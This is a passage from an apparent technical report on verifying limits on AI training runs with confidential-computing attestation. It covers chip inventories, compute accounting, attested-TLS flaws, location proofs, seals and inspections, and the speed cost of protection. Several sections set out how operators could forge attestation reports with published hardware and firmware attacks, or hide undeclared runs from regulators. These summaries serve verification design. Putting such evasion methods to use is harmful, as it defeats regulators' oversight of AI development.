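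Six kinds of remedy could narrow these gaps, and they cover the host and the accelerators unequally:

| Remedy | Covers host CPUs? | Covers GPUs? | Main gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attesting the whole server | Yes, including the hypervisor | Yes, if the regulator has a list of them | Servers that never report |
| Accepting only attested peers | Yes, for connections that a CVM makes | Only if the GPU or its network card makes the check | Separate groups of unattested machines |
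| An inventory of chip identities | Yes, but unlisted CPUs are hard to trace | Yes | Chips that never entered the inventory |
| Compute accounting | Poorly | Yes | Hidden work smaller than the margin of error |
| Network rules in the measured image | Yes, for the CVM's own traffic | Only for traffic that the host controls | Machines that run a different image |
| A limit on outgoing bandwidth | Yes | Yes | Work that stays inside the building |

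### Attesting the whole server

The regulator could require each server to run a single CVM with all eight GPUs, on a hypervisor that cannot start another. The verifier would then need evidence about the hypervisor, which Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) can provide. TXT measures the firmware, boot loader and hypervisor as the server starts, and stores the results in the server's TPM chip. The prototype in *Proof of Cloud* uses TXT this way, although its main purpose is to show where a CVM runs.

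A regulator who relies on this evidence has to trust the hypervisor again, but only for the claim that no unreported virtual machine ran. A bug in the hypervisor might let an operator run one. The processor would still protect the approved CVM and its log.

Reviewing the hypervisor would take considerable work. *Proof of Cloud* notes that third parties could verify the hypervisor and the server's startup firmware only if both were open source, and cloud companies often keep theirs private. TXT's record, like a CVM's launch measurement, would also miss an attacker who took over the hypervisor later. Even so, attesting the hypervisor is the most direct remedy for the cores and memory outside the CVM, because the regulator would know which software controlled them.

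### Accepting only attested peers

Baker and colleagues propose that compliant chips require a certificate from every other chip in the cluster. None of the products described so far fully implements this, but *C8s* does something similar for software. A central service issues certificates to attested workloads, and other workloads accept connections from those that hold one.

This design concentrates trust in the issuing service. An attacker who compromised it could issue fraudulent certificates and impersonate attested workloads. *C8s* reduces the risk by running the service in a CVM. The operator checks the CVM's attestation by hand when deploying the service. In an inspection, the regulator would have to make that check or run the service itself, because the operator may have a reason to admit an unapproved machine.

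Host CPUs would be relatively easy to include, since the CVM's software can check a certificate before it opens a connection. GPUs would be harder, because the data they exchange through their own network cards bypasses the host. The CVM could refuse to set up a connection to an unattested server, but continuous checks would require support in the network cards or the GPUs.

Even a perfect check of this kind would only separate attested machines from unattested ones, which could still work together. In Gloria Z's data center, four unattested servers would be enough to pass the threshold in a year without contacting an attested machine.

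### An inventory of chip identities

To find those four servers, the regulator needs a list of the chips that should report. Every recent Intel and AMD server processor with a CVM feature has a unique identifier. On Intel machines it is in the certificate that accompanies a TDX quote, and on AMD machines it is in the attestation report. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs also have unique keys. Inspectors could record these identities during a visit and then expect a report from every chip on the list.

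Several companies already maintain such lists for CPUs, mostly to show customers that a machine belongs to a reputable owner. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a simple version. An organization checks a processor's identifier against the maker's certificate, then signs its own certificate for that identifier. A verifier later compares the identifier in the organization's certificate with the one in the attestation evidence. In Sakurai's tests, this added about 5 milliseconds to verifying a TDX quote. Issuing a certificate took at most 7.1 milliseconds, so the computing time for all 2,500 host CPUs in the example would be under 18 seconds, far less than the labor of visiting the machines.

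The alternatives differ mainly in who may add a machine:

| Inventory | Who adds a machine | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organization, for machines it manages | Intel, AMD and, in emulation, Arm |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel only |
| Google's public registry | Google | Intel TDX machines in Google's cloud |
| AMD's provider-specific signing key | Cloud providers registered with AMD | AMD SEV-SNP only |
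| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A majority vote of member organizations | Machines whose location members have verified |

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's version, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Google's registry is the easiest to use today. Flashbots, a company that runs services in CVMs, has built the registry into its verification software, which can check with a single web request whether a TDX quote came from a Google machine.

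The alliance's method is closest to an inspection, because members may witness a machine in person before it enters the registry. It is also slow. The first official ceremony covered five machines at two hosting companies, according to alliance member zkVerify (2025), and the data center in Gloria Z's example has 250 times as many machines.

These lists help a verifier decide whether a machine that reports is on the list. To confirm that the reports are complete, the verifier must also check that every machine on the list has reported and that the list includes every machine in the building. The first check is simple bookkeeping. The second requires a physical count or reliable sales records, because no certificate can reveal a processor that nobody registered. Sales records would probably work better for AI accelerators than for host CPUs, which manufacturers sell in large numbers for every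 kind of business computing.

### Compute accounting

A regulator with a reliable inventory of chips can calculate how much work they could have done and compare it with the work the developer declared. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. They suggest checking the total against readings from physical sensors such as power meters, which would not rely on the chips' own reports.

The comparison is difficult because no training run uses the full theoretical capacity of its GPUs, which spend some of their time waiting for data, for one another and for slow memory. Suppose a developer declares a run that achieved 40 percent of peak. If the regulator can estimate the achievable percentage only to within one percentage point, the uncertainty is 1 percent of the data center's peak capacity, as large as the entire gap in Gloria Z's example. Baker and colleagues list estimating this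 efficiency as an open research problem.

A developer could also declare more computation than a job really used. Gloria Z suggests that an auditor repeat a random sample of the declared jobs, perhaps in a CVM that keeps the model and data private. If all jobs were the same size and 1 percent were invented, repeating 300 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one invented job. If the developer instead exaggerated every job by 1 percent, every repeated job would be overstated, but the auditor would have to measure its computation with an error below 1 percent to notice.

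Timed challenges could provide further evidence about the GPUs. The auditor asks for a calculation on the declared weights, with a deadline that a GPU can meet only if the weights are already in its fast memory. A GPU that had swapped them out for another model would miss the deadline. The auditor would have to issue challenges often and without warning, because each one checks the GPU's memory only at that moment.

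These methods suit GPUs much better than CPUs. The number of GPU operations in a training run follows from the size of the model and the amount of data. The host's work has no such formula because it depends on how the developer stores, compresses and prepares the data. Counters inside the processor could measure its activity directly, but Gloria Z notes that researchers have used them to extract secrets from CVMs in an attack called CounterSEVeillance. She lists complete accounting among the problems with no settled design, even for a single known data center.

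### Network rules and bandwidth limits

The approved image can include rules that limit where the CVM may send data, for example only to addresses on an approved list or only over connections to attested machines. The launch measurement covers these rules, so the regulator can check that the CVM is running with them. The rules apply to the host's own traffic. To cover traffic through the GPUs' direct network cards, the image would also have to restrict which connections the host may set up. A machine that boots a different image does not follow these rules.

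A limit on the data center's outgoing connection does not depend on any software in the servers. Gloria Z observes that the capacity of a network cable physically limits how much data can leave, even if every security protocol fails. In the 41-billion-parameter example, each training step takes the eight GPUs about 14 seconds and produces 82 GB of gradients. To share those gradients with an undeclared site at every step without slowing the run, the server would need a connection of about 47 gigabits per second. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, each transfer would take almost 11 minutes, and the joint run would be about 47 times slower.

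The limit would be less effective against training methods that compress gradients or exchange them rarely. It would also do little to prevent a finished model from being copied out of the data center. The 16-bit weights also occupy 82 GB, so transferring them would take the same 11 minutes. A limit of 1 megabit per second would extend the transfer to about seven and a half days but would interfere with most legitimate uses of a data center.

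None of these remedies can reveal a hidden site. To find one, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Their plan concerns thousands of AI chips in use for several months. Even 1,000 chips running for three months at $10^{15}$ operations per second each would perform almost eight times as many operations as MIRI's threshold allows. A group of 32 GPUs is well below the scale of their plan and would be much harder to find outside a known data center.

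### Which machine is on the other end of the connection?

An inventory is useful only if the regulator can tell which machine sent each report. The regulator normally communicates with a CVM over TLS, the protocol that secures most websites. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to the certificate that a server ordinarily uses to prove its identity, or replaces the certificate with that evidence. Two analyses published in 2026 found that attested TLS can leave the client unsure which machine it has reached.

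*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two protocols for connecting to an attested server, one from Intel and one proposed as an internet standard. Both replace the usual certificate, so a client learns which software the server runs but not which server it is. An attacker can divert the connection to any other machine that runs the same software in a protected environment. Sakurai argues that this is harmless unless someone can physically attack the other machine. That may be right for a customer who only wants the correct program to handle their data, but an inspector who counts machines could count one server twice if it responds in place of another. The inspector should therefore compare the chip identifier in every attestation report with the inventory.

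A relay attack is harder to detect. The client's connection ends at the attacker's machine, which presents evidence from a genuine CVM elsewhere. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of linking attestation evidence to a TLS connection during its setup. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. None of the seven linked the evidence to the key that encrypts the data sent afterwards.

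One of the seven combines the client's random number with the server's public key, as the regulator did in the earlier example of a TDX quote. That check therefore depends on the CVM keeping the matching private key secret.

Researchers disagree about how likely the key is to leak. Sakurai excludes software bugs from the analysis and concludes that an attacker would need physical access to get the key. Sardar and colleagues say the flaw is exploitable without physical access. They add that faulty random numbers, a copied machine state or malicious software could make a key predictable from the start. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. Sardar and colleagues' concern is more relevant to an inspection because the developer may have written the CVM's software and may also control the hardware. The regulator's review should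 therefore cover how the software creates and protects its keys.

Several vendors have accepted the findings. The main flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in March 2026, and the editors of one vulnerable draft standard withdrew it in July. Sardar and colleagues advise developers to attest only after the TLS connection is in place. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026), an earlier version of the same document, says that this approach can link the evidence to the key that encrypts the data. The company Privasys switched to attesting after the connection in September. Meta's private AI system was still on the list of vulnerable products that month.

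*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fix that works with existing applications. Its system, TLSLatch, attests that the server's temporary key for the connection originated inside the confidential virtual machine, and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds.

### Proving which data center a machine is in

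A chip identifier stays the same when someone moves the server, so it does not show where the machine is. Location matters partly because CVMs offer limited protection against people with laboratory equipment. *Proof of Cloud* proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines the CPU's attestation with evidence from a TPM that the data center's operator has certified.

The simpler form is for customers who rent a CVM from a cloud provider. The provider runs a virtual TPM for the CVM, and a verifier compares its boot measurements with the runtime registers in the TDX quote. This relies on the provider to operate the virtual TPM honestly. The stronger form is for a server whose hypervisor belongs to someone the verifier does not trust:

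1. As the server starts, TXT measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, and stores the results in the server's physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved values.
3. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half of that key.
4. The CVM puts a hash of the same public key in its TDX quote.
5. The verifier checks both signatures, compares the measurements, and confirms that the data center's operator issued the physical TPM's certificate.

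If an attacker runs the CVM on one machine and forwards TPM evidence from another, the key in the quote will not match the key that signed the evidence. Comparing software measurements would not be enough to detect this, because two servers running the same software have the same measurements. The operator's certificate and the CPU's unique identifier show which machines are involved.

The paper includes a formal proof that the design resists an attacker who controls all the host's software and network connections but cannot tamper with the hardware. A prototype on Google Cloud took about 0.6 seconds per check: roughly 0.3 seconds for the virtual TPM's evidence, 0.05 for the TDX quote and 0.2 for the comparison. The physical TPM took 0.55 seconds, and a TDX quote on the researchers' own server took 1.1 seconds. Using these instead would bring the total to nearly 1.9 seconds, still fast enough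 for a regulator to repeat the check many times a day.

DCEA currently works with Intel processors but not with AMD's SEV-SNP, which has no runtime registers to compare with the TPM's measurements. It also covers the host but not the GPUs, so the regulator would still need the joint attestation to connect the GPUs to the CVM.

The larger difficulty for an inspection is that the data center's operator may not be neutral. *Proof of Cloud* treats the operator as a neutral party that would lose more than it gained by tampering with its own machines, because it has a reputation to protect. A developer that owns its data center, or a state that controls one, is not neutral. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) adds that DCEA and Intel's ownership endorsements both describe the inventory at a single point in time. A dishonest operator could move an endorsed machine to another building,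 and the machine could keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or someone updated the records.

Response times could expose some long-distance relays, and Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach list time limits on simultaneous challenges among DCEA's defenses. But light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a 10-millisecond variation in response time could hide a round trip to a site 1,000 kilometers away. Their measurements of the physical TPM fluctuated noticeably, which makes it poorly suited to locating a machine.

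*Proof of Cloud* suggests that a trusted authority could certify machines outside the cloud if the machines had tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors. A treaty could give that role to inspectors, who would visit the data center, count and seal the servers, and issue TPM certificates that expire before the next visit is due.

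## What must the verifier trust, and has that trust held?

Even after inspectors have counted and sealed every server, they rely on each processor to keep its signing key secret from the processor's owner. Intel and AMD designed confidential virtual machines for cloud customers, whose main worry is a curious employee or an intruder at the cloud company. In an inspection, the operator owns the servers, can open them at any time, and may want a forbidden training run to look like an approved one. Under a treaty, the operator may also be a state, with its own laboratories and legal power over companies in its territory.

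### What the makers exclude

According to Asad and colleagues, a user of SEV-SNP must trust that AMD has put no back door in the chip, keeps its root keys secret, ships firmware with no exploitable flaws, and issues authentic certificates through its certificate service. The design also assumes that whoever holds the running server will not physically attack it. In the cloud, that is usually the company that runs the hypervisor, so the user must trust the company's staff not to tamper with the hardware, even though SEV-SNP is meant to protect against a malicious hypervisor.

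Asad and colleagues argue that recent physical attacks confirm AMD's decision to exclude such attacks from its threat model, the list of attacks a design is meant to resist. That is fair as a description of the product, but it does little to reassure an inspector, because a prover willing to cheat with software would presumably also be willing to physically tamper with the hardware.

AMD and Intel openly say that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. When researchers published a physical attack called TEE.fail, AMD planned no fix, stating in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 family, which includes the CPUs in the DGX B300, among the platforms the research covers, but keeps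 to Intel's "previous out of scope statement for these types of physical attacks". AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer about a different attack by someone with access to the motherboard.

AMD sometimes fixes flaws it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) concerns a way to run unauthorized code on the AMD Secure Processor, which signs attestation reports. The attack requires physical access, but AMD released updates anyway, and a field in the attestation report shows whether a server has the fix.

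NVIDIA's confidential mode also depends on nobody attaching equipment inside the server, because the H100's own memory and the NVLink connections between Hopper GPUs are unencrypted.

Intel and AMD also leave out many side channels, ways of inferring secrets from a program's timing or pattern of memory use. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google demonstrated some of these against Intel's CVMs in a project called TDXRay. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) advises customers to prevent such leaks by writing the software inside the CVM more carefully. AMD's *TDXRay* classifies the techniques as already documented and out of scope. In an inspection, the prover may write that software, so the regulator would also have to check it for leaks.

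### Attacks published since October 2025

Two of the most serious attacks require someone to open the server. *TEE.fail*, by a team mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered secrets from Intel and AMD machines by monitoring their memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) used a small device on the memory bus to make a processor accept old data as current.

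Other attacks require only control of the server and its software. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its signing keys. *Mior* (2026), from ETH Zurich, showed that an operator could read and change a CVM's memory on a recent AMD processor and forge valid reports. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (Khandelwal, 2026) also describes Skyfall, in which a hypervisor reads data from inside a CVM.

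Some of the Mior researchers had found two earlier flaws in AMD's design. The first, *RMPocalypse* (2025), affected every generation of AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP. The second, Fabricked, also allowed a malicious cloud company to forge reports, according to Tom's Hardware. A separate attack, *StackWarp* (2026), lets the operator interfere with a program while it runs in a CVM.

| Finding | Platform | Access needed | Guarantee lost | Maker's response |
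|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (October 2025) | All AMD processors with SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | All of them, according to the researchers | Updates |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Equipment attached to the memory bus | Secrecy of data, and on Intel the keys behind the reports | Both call it out of scope, and AMD plans no fix |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software | Integrity of the running program | Updates |
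| TDXRay (April 2026) | Intel TDX | Control of the server's software | Secrecy of some data | Intel leaves prevention to the CVM's software |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP, confirmed on Zen 5 chips | Control of the server's software | Secrecy of data and truth of the reports | Firmware for three generations |
| Root secret extraction (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the server's software and stored firmware | Truth of the chip's reports, for any firmware version | AMD saw no need for action |
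| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Brief physical access, then control of the software | Integrity of memory, and on TDX the truth of the reports | Both makers received the findings before publication |
| Mior (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP, confirmed on one Zen 5 chip | Control of the hypervisor, the startup firmware and a PCIe device | Secrecy, integrity and truth of the reports | Firmware, with further updates planned for December |
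| Skyfall (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | Secrecy of data | Microcode, with further updates planned for November |

AMD appears more often than Intel partly because of where researchers looked, and Intel has also had serious problems. In November 2026, the two companies disclosed more than 200 flaws in one round of announcements, and Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports that they included critical ones in Intel's TDX software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones could only read data.

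### Which attacks undermine attestation

Skyfall and TDXRay reveal data without changing it. Most of that data belongs to the prover, so a regulator may not care much about the leak, but the CVM also holds the key that signs its training log. An operator who recovered that key could sign false entries that look just like real ones. The Skyfall team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, after modifying the machine's kernel to make the test easier.

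StackWarp leaves the attestation report accurate, because the CVM did load the approved software. But the regulator can no longer assume that the software executed as written.

TEE.fail and the root secret extraction are worse for a regulator because they expose signing keys. Shen and Qin write that TEE.fail recovered the key that certifies a TDX server's attestation keys. An operator with such a key can sign any measurement on any computer, long after the original break-in.

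In Mior, Fabricked and DDRop, a genuine processor signs a false report. Mior copies the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, so the processor signs a report that identifies the malicious machine as the harmless one. DDRop does the equivalent on Intel TDX.

Suppose the developer with the locked training image has obtained the attestation key of one of its own Xeon processors. It boots the general-purpose Linux image and starts an undeclared run. It then signs a quote containing the locked image's measurements, the regulator's latest random number and the newest firmware version. The certificates, signature, measurements and version numbers all pass the regulator's checks, and the chip's identifier is in the inventory.

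Intel's stronger memory setting, cryptographic integrity mode, would not prevent this kind of cheating with DDRop. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it stopped them from switching someone else's CVM into debug mode, which would have exposed its memory, but not from forging the measurement of a CVM they had started themselves. The stronger mode therefore protects a cloud customer, but it gives a regulator much less protection because the prover starts the CVM in an inspection.

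### Does a broken CPU spoil the GPU's evidence?

NVIDIA's GPU attestation uses separate keys from CPU attestation, and none of the attacks in the table extracts a key from a GPU. After a CPU failure, a valid GPU report still shows that a genuine GPU with approved firmware signed the regulator's random number.

GPU attestation shows little about the workload, because only the software in the confidential VM links the GPU to the approved program. SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that their attack "also breaks GPU attestation" for this reason.

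In the example above, the developer would not need to forge the eight GPU reports, because it could collect real ones from the GPUs doing the undeclared work and submit them with the false CPU quote. A failure in the CPU therefore leaves the regulator with little more information about the workload than GPU attestation alone would have provided.

### Repairing firmware

The maker writes a fix, server manufacturers build it into their own updates, the operator installs it, and the regulator raises the minimum version it accepts. After Fabricked, for example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* listed the values a verifier should require in an attestation report. The SEV firmware's security version must be at least 29 on Milan processors, 28 on the later Genoa and 5 on the newer Turin, which has its own numbering. Milan reports must also show that a particular mitigation is active. Software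 in a CVM can also use the attestation report to confirm that the server has AMD's fix for a flaw in the loading of microcode, the processor's low-level instructions.

Fixing a flaw takes months. ETH Zurich reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025. AMD released fixes in November and December, but the public did not learn of the flaw until April 2026. During the first few months, a regulator would have accepted reports from vulnerable machines with no way to know anything was wrong. For Mior, AMD's SEV firmware update is dated August 2026, but when the attack became public in November, AMD still planned to deliver the accompanying platform firmware to server makers in December. In the meantime, a strict regulator would have had to reject reports from affected servers or accept them knowing how an operator could forge them.

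An update also doesn't restore confidence in old reports. Suppose a three-month training run finishes a week before a researcher publishes a flaw in the firmware. The log may be accurate, but the regulator can no longer rule out that the developer knew of the flaw and used it. Gloria Z advises treating machines on the old version as insecure as soon as a fix exists. A state is also more likely than a company to know of unpublished flaws, so a treaty inspector should probably have some doubts even about fully updated machines.

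### Keys that change with the firmware

AMD designed its signing keys to limit the damage from old firmware. The chip starts with a root secret $s$ and hashes it repeatedly. In simplified form, the secret for security version $v$ is

$$s_v = H^{255-v}(s),$$

where $H^{n}$ means applying the hash function $n$ times. Version 28 gets the result of 227 hashes and version 29 the result of 226. Someone who steals the secret for version 28 can hash it once more to get the one for version 27. They cannot work backward to version 29, because nobody knows how to reverse the hash. After an update, the regulator can therefore reject the old version's key and trust the new one.

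The scheme fails if someone obtains $s$, because every version's key is derived from it. Shen and Qin obtained $s$ on Milan, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP. They began by exploiting an old firmware flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes this as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on modern firmware.

AMD's description is accurate but does not help a regulator much. The first code that a chip runs cannot be changed after manufacture, and on Milan that code does not block a return to older firmware. An operator who owns the server can install the vulnerable version, extract the root secret, and sign reports that show the latest version. When Shen and Qin reported the full attack, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depended on a flaw that was already public. For an inspection, the researchers have the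 better argument. A regulator should not rely on attestation from Milan processors when the operator has a strong reason to cheat.

### The limits of revocation

If the maker knows that a key has leaked, it can revoke the certificate, and verifiers will reject reports signed with that key. But leaks are difficult to discover. Keysight (2025), writing about attacks on an older Intel technology, points out that each machine has its own key, so a leak compromises only that machine's identity. However, a verifier cannot tell from a report whether the chip or a thief signed it, so one successful physical attack can cast doubt on every machine of the same type.

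An inventory of chips helps a little, because the regulator can refuse reports from any processor not on the list, which makes keys stolen from second-hand servers useless. However, the prover owns the listed processors and can attack those instead, and it has no reason to disclose a successful attack.

Revocation is also the wrong remedy for Mior and DDRop, because the key never leaves the chip in either attack. The regulator can require new firmware to address Mior. DDRop exploits the memory's lack of protection against old data, and a full remedy would probably need new hardware. Until then, physical security would have to keep the attack device out of the server.

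### Who controls the certifying keys?

An operator with enough influence over a chip's maker could fake reports without attacking the chip. Gloria Z explains that anyone who can certify a key can in principle produce valid reports for any measurement, even without a processor. The makers' certifying keys are therefore as important to an inspection as the chips themselves. Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one".

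Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all headquartered in California. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the size of training runs, and a Chinese inspector receives a correct TDX quote from an American data center. The American government might have ordered Intel to certify an extra key and hand it over, and the inspector could not detect this from the quote. The GPU reports would not help either, since they could come from real GPUs.

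An American inspector at a Chinese data center with the same hardware would have less reason to fear a false pass. But the Chinese operator might suspect that the makers had built in a way to copy its models, or that the American government could fake a report of a violation. If China used its own processors, the American inspector would have the problem the Chinese inspector had. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable to rely only on makers based in one country.

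### The case that this is disabling

A skeptic could argue that attestation has no place in a treaty between rivals. It relies on secrets inside chips that one side owns, made by a company under one side's laws. A forged report leaves no trace, so the verifier might never learn of the deception. University researchers have also forged reports on modest budgets. The parts for one DDRop device cost $159. At one device per processor, parts for all 2,500 host CPUs in a data center with 10,000 GPUs would cost about $400,000, which is very little for a state.

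Baker and colleagues accept much of this. They list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with verification that relies on features built into AI chips. They also say that operators could probably get around such features until research makes substantial progress, and that some existing chips may need replacing.

Gloria Z is more hopeful. She notes that complex systems always have bugs, and that many published flaws do not prove the whole approach unsound. Closed designs slow research, so more openness and years of attacks by friendly experts could build confidence. She adds that AI's skill at finding security flaws raises the standard chips must meet but also speeds up repairs. However, she separates the makers' control of the keys from ordinary bugs and lists it among the problems with no settled design.

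The skeptic is right about today's hardware if attestation is the only evidence. Several proposed safeguards would make forgery harder, though each covers only part of the problem.

### Open designs and chip inspection

Chip designers can publish the design of the part of a chip that holds the root of trust, so that both sides can examine it. Gloria Z names OpenTitan and Caliptra as established projects of this kind, and notes that open designs have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. She expects more to follow, because governments and companies that distrust one another already use the same published encryption methods and the same Linux kernel.

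Open designs would have helped outside researchers look for errors like those in AMD's boot code before AMD made millions of chips. But an open design does not show that a particular chip matches it. To check that, inspectors would have to image the chip's circuits and compare them with the design files. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved research problem. They also call for open, carefully vetted hardware for secure boot and confidential computing, which the makers of leading AI chips would then have to adopt.

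An auditor could watch the chips being made at the factory and vouch for them, but Gloria Z observes that everyone else would then have to trust the auditor. Inspectors from both sides could watch together, but neither side could be certain of catching every change in a process with hundreds of steps.

Even if the chip matched its design perfectly, the memory outside the processor would still be exposed, and the match would not establish who had certified the keys.

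### Several independent keys

Gloria Z suggests spreading trust across more keys. For example, each server could carry a security chip from each side of the agreement, and the verifier could accept a report only if both chips and the processor had signed it. A government that controlled Intel's keys could not forge the signature from the other side's chip.

The extra chips would have to measure something independently of the CPU. If they only signed whatever measurement the CPU gave them, an operator could use an attack like Mior to get them all to sign a false one.

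Inspectors could also record each processor's public key when they install it, and reject any other key, even one with a valid certificate. The maker could then no longer vouch for a machine that does not exist, but it could still cheat if it had kept a copy of the secret it put in the chip. CENSUS found in its review of Google's servers that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a server's attestation key.

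A physically unclonable function could remove that copy. This is a circuit whose output depends on tiny, uncontrollable differences between chips, so each chip generates its own secret and the maker never has to supply one. Gloria Z mentions it as the main exception to her view that key provenance always requires trust. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the circuit works as described and that nobody read out the secret at the factory.

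### Seals, cameras and random inspections

Cloud companies already use cameras and locked cages to deter their own staff. In an inspection, the company or state that controls those cameras may be the one cheating, so inspectors would need their own cameras, as well as seals that show whether anyone has opened a server. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture.

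Seals would make ordinary maintenance harder. Memory modules fail, and in a data center with 1,250 servers someone may need to open a machine every few days. An inspector would have to attend each repair, or the operator would have to leave broken servers off until the next visit. Inspectors would also have to look inside each server before first sealing it, because De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could plant a device during delivery.

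Random inspections could catch devices that stay in place. In the data center above, four servers would be enough to exceed MIRI's treaty threshold within a year. Suppose the operator has fitted all four with hidden devices, and inspectors open 100 servers at random each month. The chance of finding at least one of the four on a single visit is

$$1-\left(\frac{1150}{1250}\right)^4 \approx 28\ \text{percent},$$

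and over twelve visits it rises to about 98 percent. The operator must not know which servers the inspectors will choose, or have time to remove the devices once they arrive. DDRop takes only minutes to install, so even an hour's notice might be too much.

Inspections are much less likely to catch an attack that extracts a key, because the operator needs the equipment only once and can then remove it, perhaps before the first inspection. To guard against this, physical safeguards would have to cover the processor from the factory onward, and inspectors would have to reject any processor with a gap in its history.

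The regulator could also have an approved program time its own memory reads, which might reveal an attack that slows the memory, as the TEE.fail equipment did. DDRop runs at full speed, so this test would not detect it.

### Domestic regulation and international agreements

Unlike a treaty inspector, a domestic regulator can search a building, demand records and question staff under oath. A company that wanted to attack its own processors would need several skilled employees to commit a crime and keep quiet about it. Chipmakers usually have little to gain from helping with such an attack, although one that sells a developer billions of dollars' worth of chips has some incentive to help.

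| | Domestic regulation | Agreement between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Who might attack the hardware | Employees who risk prosecution | Government engineers whom the state protects |
| Who has power over the chip's maker | Often the regulator's own government | Possibly the prover's government |
| Who might know of unpublished flaws | A few specialists | Intelligence agencies on both sides |
| What happens after a suspicious report | A search, a fine or a court case | Negotiation, or a withdrawal from the agreement |
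| Reasonable use of joint attestation | Main evidence, with audits and spot checks | One source of evidence among several |

Joint attestation on current hardware could be useful now for domestic rules, if the regulator insists on recent firmware, refuses vulnerable processors such as Milan, and inspects some servers in person. This fits Petrie and Aarne's judgment that similar checks might be secure enough for domestic use. The regulator would have to keep up with security updates. Gloria Z warns that busy organizations neglect updates, ignore revoked keys and let checks become a formality, and says she would look for such lapses first if she wanted to cheat.

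Some verifiers fall between a domestic regulator and a treaty inspector. For example, a European regulator that oversees an American developer has legal power over the company's European business, but not over the makers of its chips or a data center in Texas. Its position would resemble a domestic regulator's while the two governments cooperated, and a treaty inspector's if they stopped.

Verification between rival states has to work even if one is determined to hide a violation. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, only one of which consists of features built into the chips. A state might be able to forge a CPU quote in secret, but it would find it harder to keep the forgery consistent with power readings, staff testimony and a rival's intelligence for the months that a large training run takes.

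## How much speed does joint protection cost?

Joint attestation itself takes little time. Schambach and colleagues needed about 1.2 seconds to collect and check the evidence from a TDX machine and an H200 GPU, with the verifier on the same server. But the evidence is useful only if the CPU's memory encryption and the GPU's confidential mode stay on throughout the run, and both slow some of the machine's work.

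The most detailed figures for a recent server come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which describes tests on one machine with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs, the model before the B300. Its authors, Asad and Grunseid, ran each workload twice on the same disks and GPUs, once in a TDX virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode and once in an ordinary virtual machine with that mode off. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and so benefits from a small measured slowdown.

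### Results on eight B200 GPUs

Joint protection reduced the throughput of inference, in which a trained model answers requests, by 1 to 3 percent on well-tuned software. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 3 percent on eight GPUs and 1.5 percent on four. With standard software and settings, the loss was usually 30 to 40 percent. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost 34 to 39 percent.

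Protection slowed training more than tuned inference. It lengthened a training step for a 41-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format by 13 percent, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, it lengthened the step by 11 percent, from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds.

Protection slowed the 41-billion-parameter model more in FP8, an 8-bit format meant to speed up the arithmetic. A step took 18.0 seconds instead of 14.5, or 24 percent longer. FP8 was slower than the 16-bit format on this server even without protection, so an operator would have little reason to choose it there.

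A 13 percent increase in running time would extend a 90-day training run to about 102 days. The developer could still finish in 90 days by using about 13 percent more servers, if the work divided perfectly among them.

### Where the time goes

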